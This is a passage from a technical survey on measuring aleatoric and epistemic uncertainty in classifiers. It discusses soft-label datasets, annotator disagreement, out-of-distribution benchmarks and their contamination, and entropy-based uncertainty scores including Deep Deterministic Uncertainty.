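Collecting only a few votes per image also makes it harder to identify the ambiguous ones. In a hypothetical dataset, 5% of the images have a true 80/20 split between two labels, and the other 95% are nearly clean, at 98/2. A researcher who collects three votes per image and keeps those with any disagreement would keep 48% of the 80/20 images and 5.9% of the nearly clean ones. Because the nearly clean images are so much more common, they would make up 70% of the images kept as ambiguous.

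### Image collections with several votes

Schmarje and colleagues combined ten datasets with several annotations per image into a benchmark called Data-Centric Image Classification (DCIC), which tests methods for improving labels. One of the datasets consists of computer-drawn circles and ellipses, although they describe all ten as real-world. "Agreement" in the table is the average percentage of an image's votes that went to its most popular class.

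| Dataset | Subject | Images | Classes | Annotations per image | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | animals and vehicles | 10,000 | 10 | 51.1 | 95% |
| Plankton | underwater plankton | 12,280 | 10 | 24.4 | 93% |
| Turkey | injuries to turkeys | 8,040 | 3 | 14.9 | 92% |
| TreeVersity#1 | plants, one tag per person | 9,489 | 6 | 14.8 | 89% |
| MiceBone | collagen fibres in mouse bone | 7,240 | 3 | 15.3 | 85% |
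| Benthic | seafloor life | 4,867 | 10 | 4.5 | 83% |
| Synthetic | coloured circles and ellipses | 15,000 | 6 | 98.9 | 74% |
| QualityMRI | quality of medical scans | 310 | 2 | 99.9 | 72% |
| TreeVersity#6 | plants, several tags per person | 9,826 | 6 | 35.5 | 67% |
| Pig | injuries to pigs' tails | 10,237 | 4 | 7.3 | 65% |

Only four annotators labelled MiceBone, judging whether the fibres in part of a scan ran in similar directions, ran in different directions, or could not be assessed. An image with more than four votes therefore has repeat votes from the same people. Repeat votes show whether a person is consistent but don't add another person's opinion, so the binomial figures above are too optimistic for these images. The average number of votes is also misleading because the annotators went over a tenth of the images many times, and most images probably have far fewer than 15 votes.

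QualityMRI nominally has about 100 annotations per image, but Schmarje and colleagues explain in their supplement that the raw data contain about 24 ratings for most scans and 31 for the rest, each on a scale from 1 to 5. They turned every rating into four votes between two classes, so a 1 becomes four votes for class 0, a 2 becomes three votes for class 0 and one for class 1, and a 3 becomes two votes for each. If all 24 ratings of a scan are 3, the soft label is an even split, with the highest possible entropy, even though the raters all agreed. The soft labels in this dataset record the average grade, so a researcher who reads them as a measure of disagreement will sometimes mistake agreement for disagreement.

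### ImageNet-ReaL and images with several correct labels

ImageNet's validation set contains 50,000 photographs, each with one label from 1,000 classes. That is too many classes for a person to choose from sensibly, so *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) used six neural networks to suggest labels. Where all six networks agreed with the original label, it was kept without human review. For the remaining 24,889 images, five people judged each suggested label separately. They answered "yes" if they were 95% sure the object was in the picture, "no" if they were 95% sure it was not, and "maybe" otherwise.

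Beyer and colleagues then reduced the five answers to one decision per label using the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates how often each rater makes mistakes and gives more weight to the reliable ones. They discarded 3,163 images because none of the suggested labels for them was kept. The finished dataset, ImageNet-ReaL, has 57,553 labels for the remaining 46,837 images.

The result is a set of acceptable labels for each image, not a soft label. About 29% of the images that people re-examined contain several objects or belong to a category that ImageNet lists under more than one name, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". A photograph of a desk with a monitor and a keyboard has three correct labels, but no one doubts what it shows. The only uncertainty is which of the three labels ImageNet's creators chose. Giving each label a probability of one third would therefore record high aleatoric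 uncertainty for a clear picture. A handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9 is different because its writer meant one digit and a reader can't tell which.

Human raters never saw the images on which the networks agreed, so ImageNet-ReaL may also miss photographs that people would find ambiguous but networks do not. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-annotated the validation set using people and language models together. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images had several correct labels, and 3.8% showed nothing from any ImageNet class. Most researchers treat this test set as in-distribution, but the images in that last group, roughly 1,900, have no correct label.

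### AmbiEnt and the readings behind the votes

For text, researchers can ask people to explain what they disagree about. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) did this in AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 pairs of English sentences. The task is to decide whether the first sentence makes the second true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). In 35.2% of the pairs, more than one label is correct because a sentence has more than one meaning. For each of these labels, AmbiEnt includes a rewritten sentence that allows only the corresponding reading.

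Liu and colleagues wrote or collected 142 of the pairs themselves. A language model generated the rest, and they kept a generated pair for annotation only if a classifier gave at least two labels a probability of 0.05 or more. Two linguistics students then annotated each pair independently, and one of the researchers combined their answers. When four of the researchers checked the same 50 examples, their agreement was moderate to substantial, so the label sets are somewhat uncertain. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) uses the dataset to test whether a method can detect ambiguous input to a language model.

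To test whether ambiguity causes disagreement, Liu and colleagues showed each ambiguous pair to nine crowdworkers, first in its original form and then with the rewrites. For the pair "John and Anna are married" and "John and Anna are not a couple", five workers chose neutral and four chose contradiction. When the first sentence was rewritten to say that the two were married to each other, all nine chose contradiction. When it was rewritten to say that both were married, seven chose neutral and two chose entailment.

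Over all the pairs, Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree, rose from 0.12 to 0.67. The workers accepted 96.7% of the correct readings as possible meanings, compared with 46.7% of the distractors that Liu and colleagues had added. Most of the disagreement on these pairs therefore came from the wording rather than from careless or incompetent workers.

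The experiment shows that ambiguity produces disagreement. Because experts had already identified every pair as ambiguous, it provides little evidence about how often disagreement in an ordinary dataset comes from ambiguity. The conditions were also favourable, since the same workers had just considered the possible readings when they labelled the rewrites.

### Other reasons why annotators disagree

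Schmarje and colleagues say that mistakes make labels noisy, while subjective interpretation, vague instructions and poor images make them ambiguous. They then use "noisy" and "ambiguous" as synonyms, because they often can't tell which cause applies. A benchmark for aleatoric uncertainty needs to keep the two separate, and some datasets do more than others to achieve this.

Careless votes can make a clear image look ambiguous. If 5% of votes are random clicks among ten classes, the entropy of a clear image's votes approaches 0.28 nats as votes accumulate, about the same as a 92/8 split between two classes. Peterson and colleagues inserted an obvious image after every 20 trials and removed people who got fewer than 75% of these right. This catches people who click at random throughout, but with ten checks, someone who clicks at random on one image in ten would still pass about 95% of the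 time. The instruction to answer as quickly and accurately as possible may also have caused slips, since people spent only about 4.5 seconds per image.

Annotators may disagree because they lack expertise. Five people who can't tell two breeds of dog apart will split their votes on a photograph that a breeder would label at once. Their disagreement is epistemic uncertainty, because it comes from missing knowledge, but a soft label treats it as aleatoric. Beyer and colleagues counted the original ImageNet label as a sixth rater for animals, because that label draws indirectly on expert websites. For MiceBone, the annotators worked from reference images chosen by a domain expert. Schmarje and colleagues discarded a first practice round and checked that each annotator agreed with the expert about as well as the expert agreed with himself.

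**Instructions.** The two TreeVersity datasets come from the same collection of plant photographs and largely overlap. Agreement was 89% when Schmarje and colleagues counted only the votes of people who had given exactly one tag, but 67% when they allowed several tags per person. For Pig, they told uncertain annotators to choose the more probable class, and the more severe injury in borderline cases. The second rule shifts votes towards severe injuries for reasons unrelated to the image.

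The first rule points to a more general problem, which is that votes can hide ambiguity. If 50 people each think a picture is 80% likely to be a cat, and each votes for the more probable class, all 50 will vote "cat" and the observed entropy will be 0. Vote shares match probabilities only if people's first impressions vary in the same proportions. When the AmbiEnt workers saw the readings listed, on average 93.7% of them accepted every correct one, but a vote records only the reading that a worker settled on.

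The people who labelled the Benthic data searched whole photographs of the seafloor, but the classifier receives only a crop of 112 × 112 pixels around one object. The labellers could use the surroundings and any detail missing from the crop, so the classifier's input may be more ambiguous than their votes suggest. Schmarje and colleagues also kept only objects that at least three people had marked, which probably removed some of the hardest ones.

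Methods that correct for unreliable annotators can also remove the ambiguity that a benchmark needs. Dawid–Skene assumes that every question has one right answer and counts any other answer as an error. That is reasonable for "Is there a desk in this picture?", but if half the readers see a digit as a 4 and half see it as a 9, the method would count half of their answers as errors.

### Comparison with synthetic ambiguity

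Ambiguous images selected by human votes on real photos are more realistic than generated ones. They are hard to classify because of blur, odd angles and partly hidden objects, which a classifier will also meet in use, and a network cannot score well on them by recognising traces of an image generator. This advantage is smaller for AmbiEnt, because a language model wrote most of its sentences.

Researchers who swap labels on purpose know the true probabilities exactly, while human votes only give an estimate. Even with 50 careful, independent votes, an observed share of 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points. For Ambiguous-MNIST and AmbiGuess, whose soft labels come from neural networks, human votes would still be better evidence than the generated labels and could be used to check them. Known probabilities can also be set by convention. In DCIC's drawn shapes,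 a formula labels a yellow circle halfway between red and green as half red and half green, and nobody asked people what they would call it.

Collecting votes costs money for every image, while a trained generator can produce more images almost for free. Peterson and colleagues paid each participant $1.50, which comes to about $3,900 for CIFAR-10H before any platform fees. That is cheap, but the dataset has only ten everyday classes. Expert labels cost more, and Schmarje and colleagues consider repeated annotation infeasible for tasks with hundreds of classes. According to *probly*, earlier benchmarks had not systematically tested uncertainty methods on data whose target is a probability distribution, and the cost of repeated annotation may be one reason.

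Real datasets also contain few highly ambiguous images. In CIFAR-10H, mean agreement is 95.4% with a standard deviation of 8.9%, so by Cantelli's inequality at most 5.9% of the images, or about 590, can have an agreement of 60% or less. The real number is probably much smaller. By comparison, all 10,000 digits in the AmbiGuess test set have generated labels that are split fairly evenly between classes. Pig and TreeVersity#6 have far more disagreement than CIFAR-10H, but in both datasets an unknown share of it comes from the annotation instructions.

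## Choosing the out-of-distribution inputs and the training data

Whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on the classifier's training data. A picture of a shoe is OOD for a network trained on digits, but clean for one trained on Fashion-MNIST. Even a clearly written 4 is OOD if a researcher leaves the 4s out of the training set. A benchmark with clean, ambiguous and OOD groups therefore has to specify the training data as well as the test images.

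### The training mixture

| Training data | Plain 4 | 4 or 9 | Shoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | clean | ambiguous and unfamiliar | OOD |
| MNIST and ambiguous digits | clean | ambiguous | OOD |
| MNIST without the 4s | OOD | no clear group | OOD |
| Fashion-MNIST | OOD | OOD | clean |

For research on aleatoric uncertainty, Weiss and colleagues recommend training on a mixed set of 70,000 images, one in seven of which is ambiguous. They warn that without such training, their ambiguous test digits also cause epistemic uncertainty. By comparison, half the images in Dirty-MNIST are ambiguous, according to its paper.

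The wrong training set can make a good uncertainty score look bad. An ensemble trained only on MNIST may have high mutual information on a digit that could be a 4 or a 9, because its training data had few or no such digits. A researcher who expects low epistemic uncertainty on every ambiguous digit will wrongly count this as an error. Two papers could report opposite results for the same score on the same test images if only one trained on a mixture of clean and ambiguous digits.

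Inputs also vary in how familiar they are to the classifier. Weiss and colleagues call an input OOD if the training set represents it too poorly for the network to generalise to it. Spratling (2023) argues in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers* that everything outside the training set is new to the classifier, so any boundary between in-distribution and OOD is arbitrary.

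Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) define OOD formally in *OpenOOD v1.5*. A source is OOD if, for any share below 100%, some set of image-label pairs has more than that share of the source's probability and zero probability under the training distribution. This settles extreme cases, such as shoes labelled "shoe", which are OOD for a digit classifier. It doesn't settle how to treat a digit that could be a 4 or a 9. Such digits don't meet the condition if the source of MNIST occasionally produces them, yet a network that has seen only a handful among 60,000 images may have learned very little about them.

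Some methods add OOD images to the training data so the network learns to be unsure about them. The test must then use different OOD classes. Zhang and colleagues admit that the first version of their benchmark broke this rule, which turned OOD detection into ordinary classification.

Even when the training and test outliers come from separate classes, their similarity affects the result. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, training with outliers raised AUROC from 80.3% to 88.3% on a group of OOD images that included some similar to the training outliers. On a group of less similar images, AUROC rose only from 77.8% to 81.4%. The lower figure in each pair is for the standard baseline, an ordinary network scored by its highest class probability.

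### Far and near inputs

*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) distinguishes two ways test data can differ from training data. In a semantic shift, the test images come from classes absent from the training data. In a covariate shift, the images look different, but the correct label for any given image stays the same. Researchers also divide new classes into near and far ones.

Clothing is far-OOD for a digit classifier. An unseen digit is near-OOD, because it has the same pen strokes, size and background as the training digits. In a standard test described by Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) in *Open-Set Recognition*, a network is trained on six MNIST digits and has to recognise the other four as new. The baseline reaches an AUROC of 97.8%, averaged over five choices of digits. The task is easier than it sounds, but the test set contains very few ambiguous digits that could be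 confused with the new ones.

Near-OOD classes also produce inputs that fit none of the three groups. If a network was trained on 9s but not 4s, the correct label for an image that could be either digit may be "9" or may not be among the network's classes. Yang and colleagues give a similar example with violins and violas, which people can hardly tell apart unless they see the two side by side. They excluded such classes from their test set, which makes the scores easier to interpret but also removes the borderline images that a detector would have the most trouble with.

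Far-OOD inputs can cause surprising failures too. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tested detectors on simple artificial images, including plain black, white and grey ones, which a camera might produce if it were broken or its lens were covered. One detector measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training classes. With a ConvNeXt network, it accepted every black, white and grey image as in-distribution. A much simpler detector, which uses the highest class probability as its score, rejected all of them.

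### Known classes under changed conditions

If a classifier has trained only on sharp photographs, a blurred photograph of a dog, a photograph of a dog in fog or a drawing of a dog may be unlike its training data. Each image still has a correct label, "dog", among the model's classes.

They therefore need a different test. Spratling thinks a classifier should label known objects correctly under any conditions and reject unknown objects however closely they resemble the training data. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 blurred dogs correctly and with confidence. It scores 90% on an accuracy test. If a researcher puts the same images in the OOD group, all 90 correct answers count as missed detections, and a classifier completely confused by the blur could score higher.

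A rejection test is insufficient by itself because, as Spratling points out, a classifier could reject every unknown object, assign random labels to everything else and still score very well. Whether an input should be rejected also depends on the task. A phone with a smashed screen is still a phone, but a system that looks for damaged products should flag it.

The assumption that the correct label stays the same can also fail. Heavy blur can make a clear 4 look like either a 4 or a 9, so that the image is both unfamiliar and ambiguous. ImageNet-C, a standard set of corrupted photographs, has 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Any classifier's entropy should rise when an image loses the detail needed to identify it, so researchers can't assume that all the extra uncertainty on corrupted images is epistemic.

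Zhang and colleagues tested OOD detectors while counting images under changed conditions as in-distribution. They added corrupted photographs, artistic versions of known objects and a newly collected test set to the usual ImageNet images. With the highest class probability as the detection score, AUROC against near-OOD images fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most of the other detectors lost more than ten points. They conclude that detectors tend to mistake changed conditions for new classes.

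Part of that drop may reflect useful warnings. The classifier's accuracy on the in-distribution images fell from 76.2% to 54.4% when the changed images were included, so it mislabelled almost half of the combined set. Under Zhang and colleagues' rules, a detector makes an error when it flags a drawing of a dog, but the flag would prevent a mistake if the classifier were going to mislabel the drawing. Their formal definition arguably makes many corrupted photographs OOD as well, because the original source would almost never produce them.

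Yang and colleagues describe a separate group of researchers who count an image as in-distribution only if the classifier labels it correctly. By that standard, newer detectors do no better than the highest class probability. A benchmark must specify whether detectors should find new classes or probable errors, because a warning can be correct for only one of these purposes.

### Current test sets

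OpenOOD v1.5 is a suite of datasets and code for comparing OOD detectors. Its standard benchmarks use these combinations:

| In-distribution | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet, with 200 or 1,000 classes | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

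The suite uses separate images for tuning detectors and for the final test, and the two sets share no OOD classes. Earlier researchers had often tuned their detectors on the test images, which makes the results too optimistic. In 2026, *probly* still follows this design for ImageNet, with SSB-hard and NINCO as near-OOD data and iNaturalist and Textures as far-OOD data.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD datasets for CIFAR into near and far groups by content. For ImageNet, they sorted them by how well existing detectors performed, because its 1,000 classes are so varied. The finding that near-OOD images are harder on ImageNet therefore partly follows from how the groups were chosen. Content does not always predict difficulty, since the baseline on CIFAR-100 has a higher AUROC on the near group (80.3%) than on the far group (77.8%).

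#### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

SSB-hard is the difficult ImageNet split of Vaze and colleagues' Semantic Shift Benchmark. They started with a larger version of ImageNet that has about 11,000 classes and removed the 1,000 that classifiers normally train on. ImageNet's classes form a tree of concepts, with "elephant" below "mammal" and "mammal" below "animal". For each remaining class, they added up the number of steps through the tree to each of the 1,000 removed classes. They used these totals to choose 1,000 classes for a hard split and 1,000 for an easy one, with 50,000 images in each split. The version in OpenOOD has 49,000 images from 980 classes.

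AUROC was five to six points lower on the hard split than on the easy one, so the totals do partly reflect difficulty. However, a new class could be almost identical to one of the 1,000 known classes and still have a large total distance because it is far from the other 999.

The benchmark also has splits for birds, cars and aircraft. For birds, the researchers used 312 labelled features, such as bill shape and breast colour, to measure how closely each unseen species resembles the known ones. "New class" has a clearer meaning here than in general photographs, since all the images show birds and only the species changes.

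#### NINCO

NINCO stands for "No ImageNet Class Objects" and contains 5,879 images from 64 classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected every image themselves and removed any that showed even part of an object from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, or that they were unsure about. They consulted dictionaries and Wikipedia in difficult cases. For example, they kept the northern elephant seal because it lacks the ears of a sea lion, which is an ImageNet class. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls NINCO reliable because of this manual check.

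The classes are not a random sample of things a classifier might encounter, and Bitterwolf and colleagues say that no such sample is possible. Results differ greatly between classes. The researchers set detectors to accept 95% of in-distribution images and measured the false-positive rate, the share of OOD images also accepted. Their best detector overall accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, often confusing them with sea lions, and 84% of donuts, confusing them with bagels. An average over all 64 classes depends heavily on how many such lookalikes the researchers included, so they recommend publishing the result for each class.

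### Contamination by known classes

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO after finding objects from ImageNet classes in many of the older OOD sets for ImageNet. They inspected 400 random images from each set and ignored the unclear ones, which made up at most 6.7% of each sample.

| Test set | Images containing an ImageNet class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
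| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| COOD | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSetClasses | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| Textures, with four classes removed | 20.0% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

With samples of this size, the SSB-hard figure has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, which is far too small to explain the problem.

Some of these images are plain errors because their whole class should have been left out of the OOD set. Places includes hayfields, for example, although "hay" is an ImageNet class. Other images contain a known object by accident, such as a plate beside a table knife or a zebra in a set of striped textures. These count as contamination because Bitterwolf and colleagues require an OOD image to contain no known object, even in the background. Someone who wants a warning whenever the main object is new might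 disagree with that rule.

Contamination of the OOD set with objects from known classes can reward the worse classifier. One photograph shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, with oranges in the background. A strong network classified the oranges correctly with high confidence, and the test counted this as a failure to detect an OOD image. A weaker network predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, and the test counted this as a successful detection.

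On SSB-hard, a detector that separates known from unknown objects perfectly, and treats the contaminated images like any other in-distribution images, would rank the 58.4% of genuine OOD images correctly every time and the other 41.6% correctly half the time. Its AUROC would be 0.584 + 0.416 × ½ = 0.79, and its false-positive rate would be 0.95 × 41.6%, or about 40%. Real detectors could exceed that AUROC, because a small object in the background may make an image look less familiar than an ordinary test photograph. But a score of 0.79 on SSB-hard doesn't mean that a detector fails on a fifth of the comparisons it should get right.

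Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect by removing the contaminated images from their samples. On Species, the false-positive rate fell by 25.6 percentage points for the detector based on the highest class probability and by 33.2 points for the one based on internal representations. Contamination had therefore made both detectors look worse than they were and hidden some of the difference between them. More than 85% of one strong detector's apparent false positives on Species contained a known object.

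### Shortcuts

If the OOD images differ from the training images in brightness, sharpness or background, a detector can also score well by responding to that difference, without detecting that the object is new.

Total pixel brightness would separate many MNIST images from Fashion-MNIST images, although it contains no information about what a digit is. A digit consists of thin strokes on a black background, while a coat or a bag fills much of its picture. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the average pixel is about 0.13 in MNIST and 0.29 in Fashion-MNIST. A high AUROC on this pair is therefore weak evidence that a detector would notice a new kind of symbol drawn in similar thin strokes.

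Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?*, call it simplistic to take OOD images from a second dataset, as in MNIST against Fashion-MNIST. They instead split ImageNet, so both groups of classes come from the same collection of photographs. They computed a network's average internal representation for each class, grouped similar classes step by step into a tree, and took 266 classes from each side of the first branch. However, the first branch separates the classes whose representations differ most, so a detector may still rely on broad differences in appearance.

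Yang and colleagues tested whether detectors respond more to appearance or to new classes. They compared ImageNet-R, which contains known objects in unusual styles, with their own dataset, ImageNet-OOD, which contains new objects photographed in the usual way. They used a separate network to measure how far each image was from its nearest ImageNet neighbours, then divided each dataset into 100 subsets by distance. At similar distances, newer detectors were better at picking out known objects in unusual styles than at picking out new objects.

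This is fairly direct evidence of a shortcut, though "similar distance" depends on the network that measured it. A smaller demonstration by Yang and colleagues avoids this limitation. When they zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier's prediction stayed the same, but two detectors ranked the image much closer to the OOD end. The detectors also responded strongly to changed conditions when the researchers applied them to untrained networks, which can't have learned any classes.

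Researchers can reduce shortcuts by choosing known and unknown classes from the same source, but this tends to increase contamination. The five sets in the table that come from the larger ImageNet collection are all at least 20% contaminated. The two cleanest sets, iNaturalist plants and OpenImage-O, come from elsewhere, so a detector may be able to identify them by their source.

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to avoid both problems. They took 31,807 images in 637 classes from the larger ImageNet collection, after removing every class above or below a known one in the tree of concepts. They also removed all living things, whose classes overlap in ways the tree doesn't show (a cow is a herbivore, for instance), and spent 26 hours checking classes and images by hand. ImageNet-OOD therefore has no animal classes, while more than half of NINCO's classes are species, so a detector that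 does well on one may not do well on the other.

### Pretrained models and "unseen" classes

Many current classifiers start from a network already trained on a much larger collection, which is then fine-tuned for the task on a smaller set of labelled images. A class that is missing from the smaller set can be common in the larger one, in which case the network was already trained on examples of it.

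Vaze and colleagues ran into this problem themselves. One model, a vision transformer, detected new ImageNet classes better than its accuracy on the known classes would predict. It had already trained on the larger ImageNet collection, including the classes in the "unseen" splits. ImageNet also contains some of the classes in the bird, car and aircraft tests, so for those tests they started from a network trained on photographs of places instead.

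It is less clear how much earlier exposure improves the scores. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether pretraining on the larger ImageNet collection helped most with the NINCO classes that also occur there, and found no substantial difference. The fur seals illustrate why it might not help. A classifier for the larger collection correctly identified 92% of the Galápagos fur seals, yet the best detector, which used a network pretrained on that collection, accepted 98% of them as known. The distinction could be learned from the pretraining data, but the detector failed to use it. The check was a single comparison of overlapping and non-overlapping classes, and pretraining could still improve the internal representations for all of them.

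The difficulty is greater for models such as CLIP, which were trained on a very large number of images paired with text. Zhang and colleagues explicitly exempt these models from their rule that a classifier should train only on in-distribution images. They found that CLIP did much better than an ordinary ImageNet classifier on far-OOD images, with mixed results on near-OOD ones. Without searching the pretraining data, nobody can tell how many of the test classes were new to CLIP.

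For a pretrained model, "OOD" may mean only that an object is missing from the list of classes. A network pretrained on thousands of images of shoes and then trained to classify digits has no correct label for a shoe, even though shoes were in its pretraining data. The digit benchmark assumes that epistemic uncertainty should be high on clothing, and this assumption needs a separate justification for such a network.

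## Uncertainty scores and what each should do on the three groups

To compare clean, ambiguous and OOD inputs, a researcher has to turn a classifier's outputs into one number per image. Some scores use the class probabilities from a single network, and others need several sets of probabilities for the same image. Feature density instead measures how typical the image's internal representation is of the training data.

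### Scores from one network

A classifier's last step is usually the softmax function, which converts its raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1. The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these numbers, max p_c. Low values indicate uncertainty, so the uncertainty score is often 1 − max p_c. If the network labels a clear image of a 4 as "4" with probability 0.97, the score is 0.03.

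Softmax entropy is the entropy of the same probabilities, H(p) = −Σ p_c ln p_c. Unlike the maximum, it depends on how the network divides the rest of the probability. If "4" and "9" get 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.693. If "4" gets 0.5 and the other nine digits share the rest equally, the entropy is 1.792. The maximum is 0.5 in both cases.

*Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Kotelevskii and Panov, 2024) shows that each score corresponds to a way of grading predictions. Suppose the true probabilities of "4" and "9" for an input are 0.6 and 0.4. Always answering "4" would be wrong 40% of the time, which is 1 − max p_c. Reporting the true probabilities instead would give an expected log loss of 0.673, which is the entropy. A well-trained network's probabilities estimate the true ones for in-distribution inputs, so both scores are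 reasonable measures of aleatoric uncertainty there.

### Scores from several networks

The other probability-based scores need M sets of class probabilities, p₁ to p_M, for each image. To get them from an ensemble, researchers train M networks on the same data from different random starting weights. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) report in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that ensembles usually have five to ten members, because each one takes a lot of computation to train.

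Dropout needs only one network. Researchers randomly switch off some of its units during training, keep doing so at test time, and run the same image through it repeatedly. A variational Bayesian network stores a mean and a variance, instead of a single value, for each weight and draws new weights at random for each run.

The average prediction is p̄ = (1/M) Σ p_m, and the three scores are:

- predictive entropy = H(p̄)
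- expected entropy = (1/M) Σ H(p_m)
- mutual information = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m)

Expected entropy and mutual information therefore add up to predictive entropy. That follows from the definitions, but the difference also has a meaning of its own. It equals

(1/M) Σ_m Σ_c p_{m,c} ln(p_{m,c} / p̄_c),

which is the average divergence of the members' predictions from their common average. It is never negative, and it is zero only when all members output the same probabilities.

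Mutual information, a term from information theory, is the average drop in a label's entropy when we learn which randomly picked member's probabilities it was drawn from. Learning which of M equally likely members was picked provides at most ln M nats, so an ensemble of five can't have a mutual information above 1.609, while predictive entropy for ten digits can reach 2.303. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) examines which combinations of the two parts are possible for a given number of samples and classes. With only one sample, mutual information is always zero, as *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) notes for its single-sample baseline.

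Papers do not use these names consistently. *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* uses "softmax entropy" for the expected entropy, which is the entropy averaged over samples, while Mukhoti and colleagues use it for the entropy of a single network.

### A two-member example

Suppose the only classes are "4" and "9" and the ensemble has two members. The pairs in the table are the probabilities of "4" and "9".

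| Input | Member 1 | Member 2 | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous digit | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Shoe, members disagree | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Shoe, members agree | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maximum of the averaged probabilities is 0.5 for both of the first two inputs, so it cannot separate them, and neither can predictive entropy. Mutual information separates them completely.

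In the last row, both members wrongly classify the shoe as a 4 with full confidence, so every score is zero. A plain 4 would produce the same outputs, so any score computed from these probabilities would be the same for both images.

Mukhoti and colleagues found this kind of failure on Two Moons, a standard toy dataset in which two classes of points form interlocking crescents. They trained three networks on 2,000 points. The ensemble's predictive entropy was high only along the boundary between the classes and stayed low even far from any training data. The researchers attributed this mainly to the simplicity of the data, which leads all the ensemble members to generalise in the same way. Mutual information must also have been low in those regions, because it can never exceed predictive entropy.

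### Why one network's entropy is unreliable on OOD inputs

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss on the training images. If these are all digits, the loss doesn't depend on the probabilities the network predicts for an image of a shoe. Many settings of the weights fit the digits about equally well but give different outputs for the shoe. There is also no correct output, because p(y | x) is undefined for the shoe. Kotelevskii and Panov give the example of a pigeon shown to a classifier of cats and dogs, and list as a limitation that their own approach needs some p(y | x) even there.

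Mukhoti and colleagues illustrate the effect with five networks trained on points along a line, each with one of two labels. Points near −4 and 4 were ambiguous because both labels occurred there, and the stretch from −2 to 2 was OOD. The networks' softmax entropies were reliably high near −4 and 4 but could be anywhere from low to high between −2 and 2. The ensemble's mutual information was high only between −2 and 2, while its predictive entropy was high both there and at the ambiguous points. The distribution of softmax entropy also varied considerably among 30 larger networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers.

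They also prove a proposition that links a single network to an ensemble. If a shoe and an ambiguous digit have the same predictive entropy but the shoe has higher mutual information, then at least one member of the ensemble must give the shoe a lower softmax entropy than the digit. Anyone who used only that member's softmax entropy would conclude that the digit was more uncertain.

The proof relies on expected entropy being predictive entropy minus mutual information. If both inputs have a predictive entropy of 0.69, and mutual information is 0.40 for the shoe and 0.05 for the digit, their expected entropies are 0.29 and 0.64. Expected entropy is the average of the members' entropies, so at least one member's entropy must be at least 0.35 lower for the shoe than for the digit. If the predictive entropies differ slightly, this guaranteed gap shrinks by at most that difference.

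The proposition only guarantees at least one such member, and it depends on the two predictive entropies being similar. With ten classes, the shoe could well have a predictive entropy of 1.50 and a mutual information of 0.50. Its expected entropy would then be 1.00, and every member could rank it above the digit. Mukhoti and colleagues accept that not all architectures will show the problem, but conclude that nobody can know in advance whether a single network will preserve the order. This is a good reason not to rely on softmax entropy, but it doesn't show that softmax entropy always fails.

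The members' entropies do not always vary more when the members disagree more. In Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments, the variance of the members' softmax entropies was lower at both very low and very high mutual information. In the two-member example, the members disagree completely but each has an entropy of zero, so the variance is zero and neither entropy alone would distinguish the shoe from a plain 4.

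### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), the single-network method that Mukhoti and colleagues presented along with Dirty-MNIST, measures aleatoric uncertainty with softmax entropy and epistemic uncertainty with a separate density.

#### Training the network

DDU starts with an ordinary classifier, trained in the usual way except for a constraint on its layers. The aim is for distances between images to carry over, at least roughly, to distances between their features, the numbers the network computes just before its final classification layer. Formally, for any two images x₁ and x₂,

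K_L d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U d(x₁, x₂),

where f(x) is the feature vector, d measures distance, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower limit stops the network from mapping very different images to almost the same features. The upper limit prevents small changes in an image from causing large changes in its features.

The network has residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so that x becomes x + g(x). Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can stretch distances. If g stretches them by a factor of at most L, the step from x to x + g(x) multiplies any distance by a factor between 1 − L and 1 + L. With L = 0.5, this step leaves two images at least half as far apart as they were.

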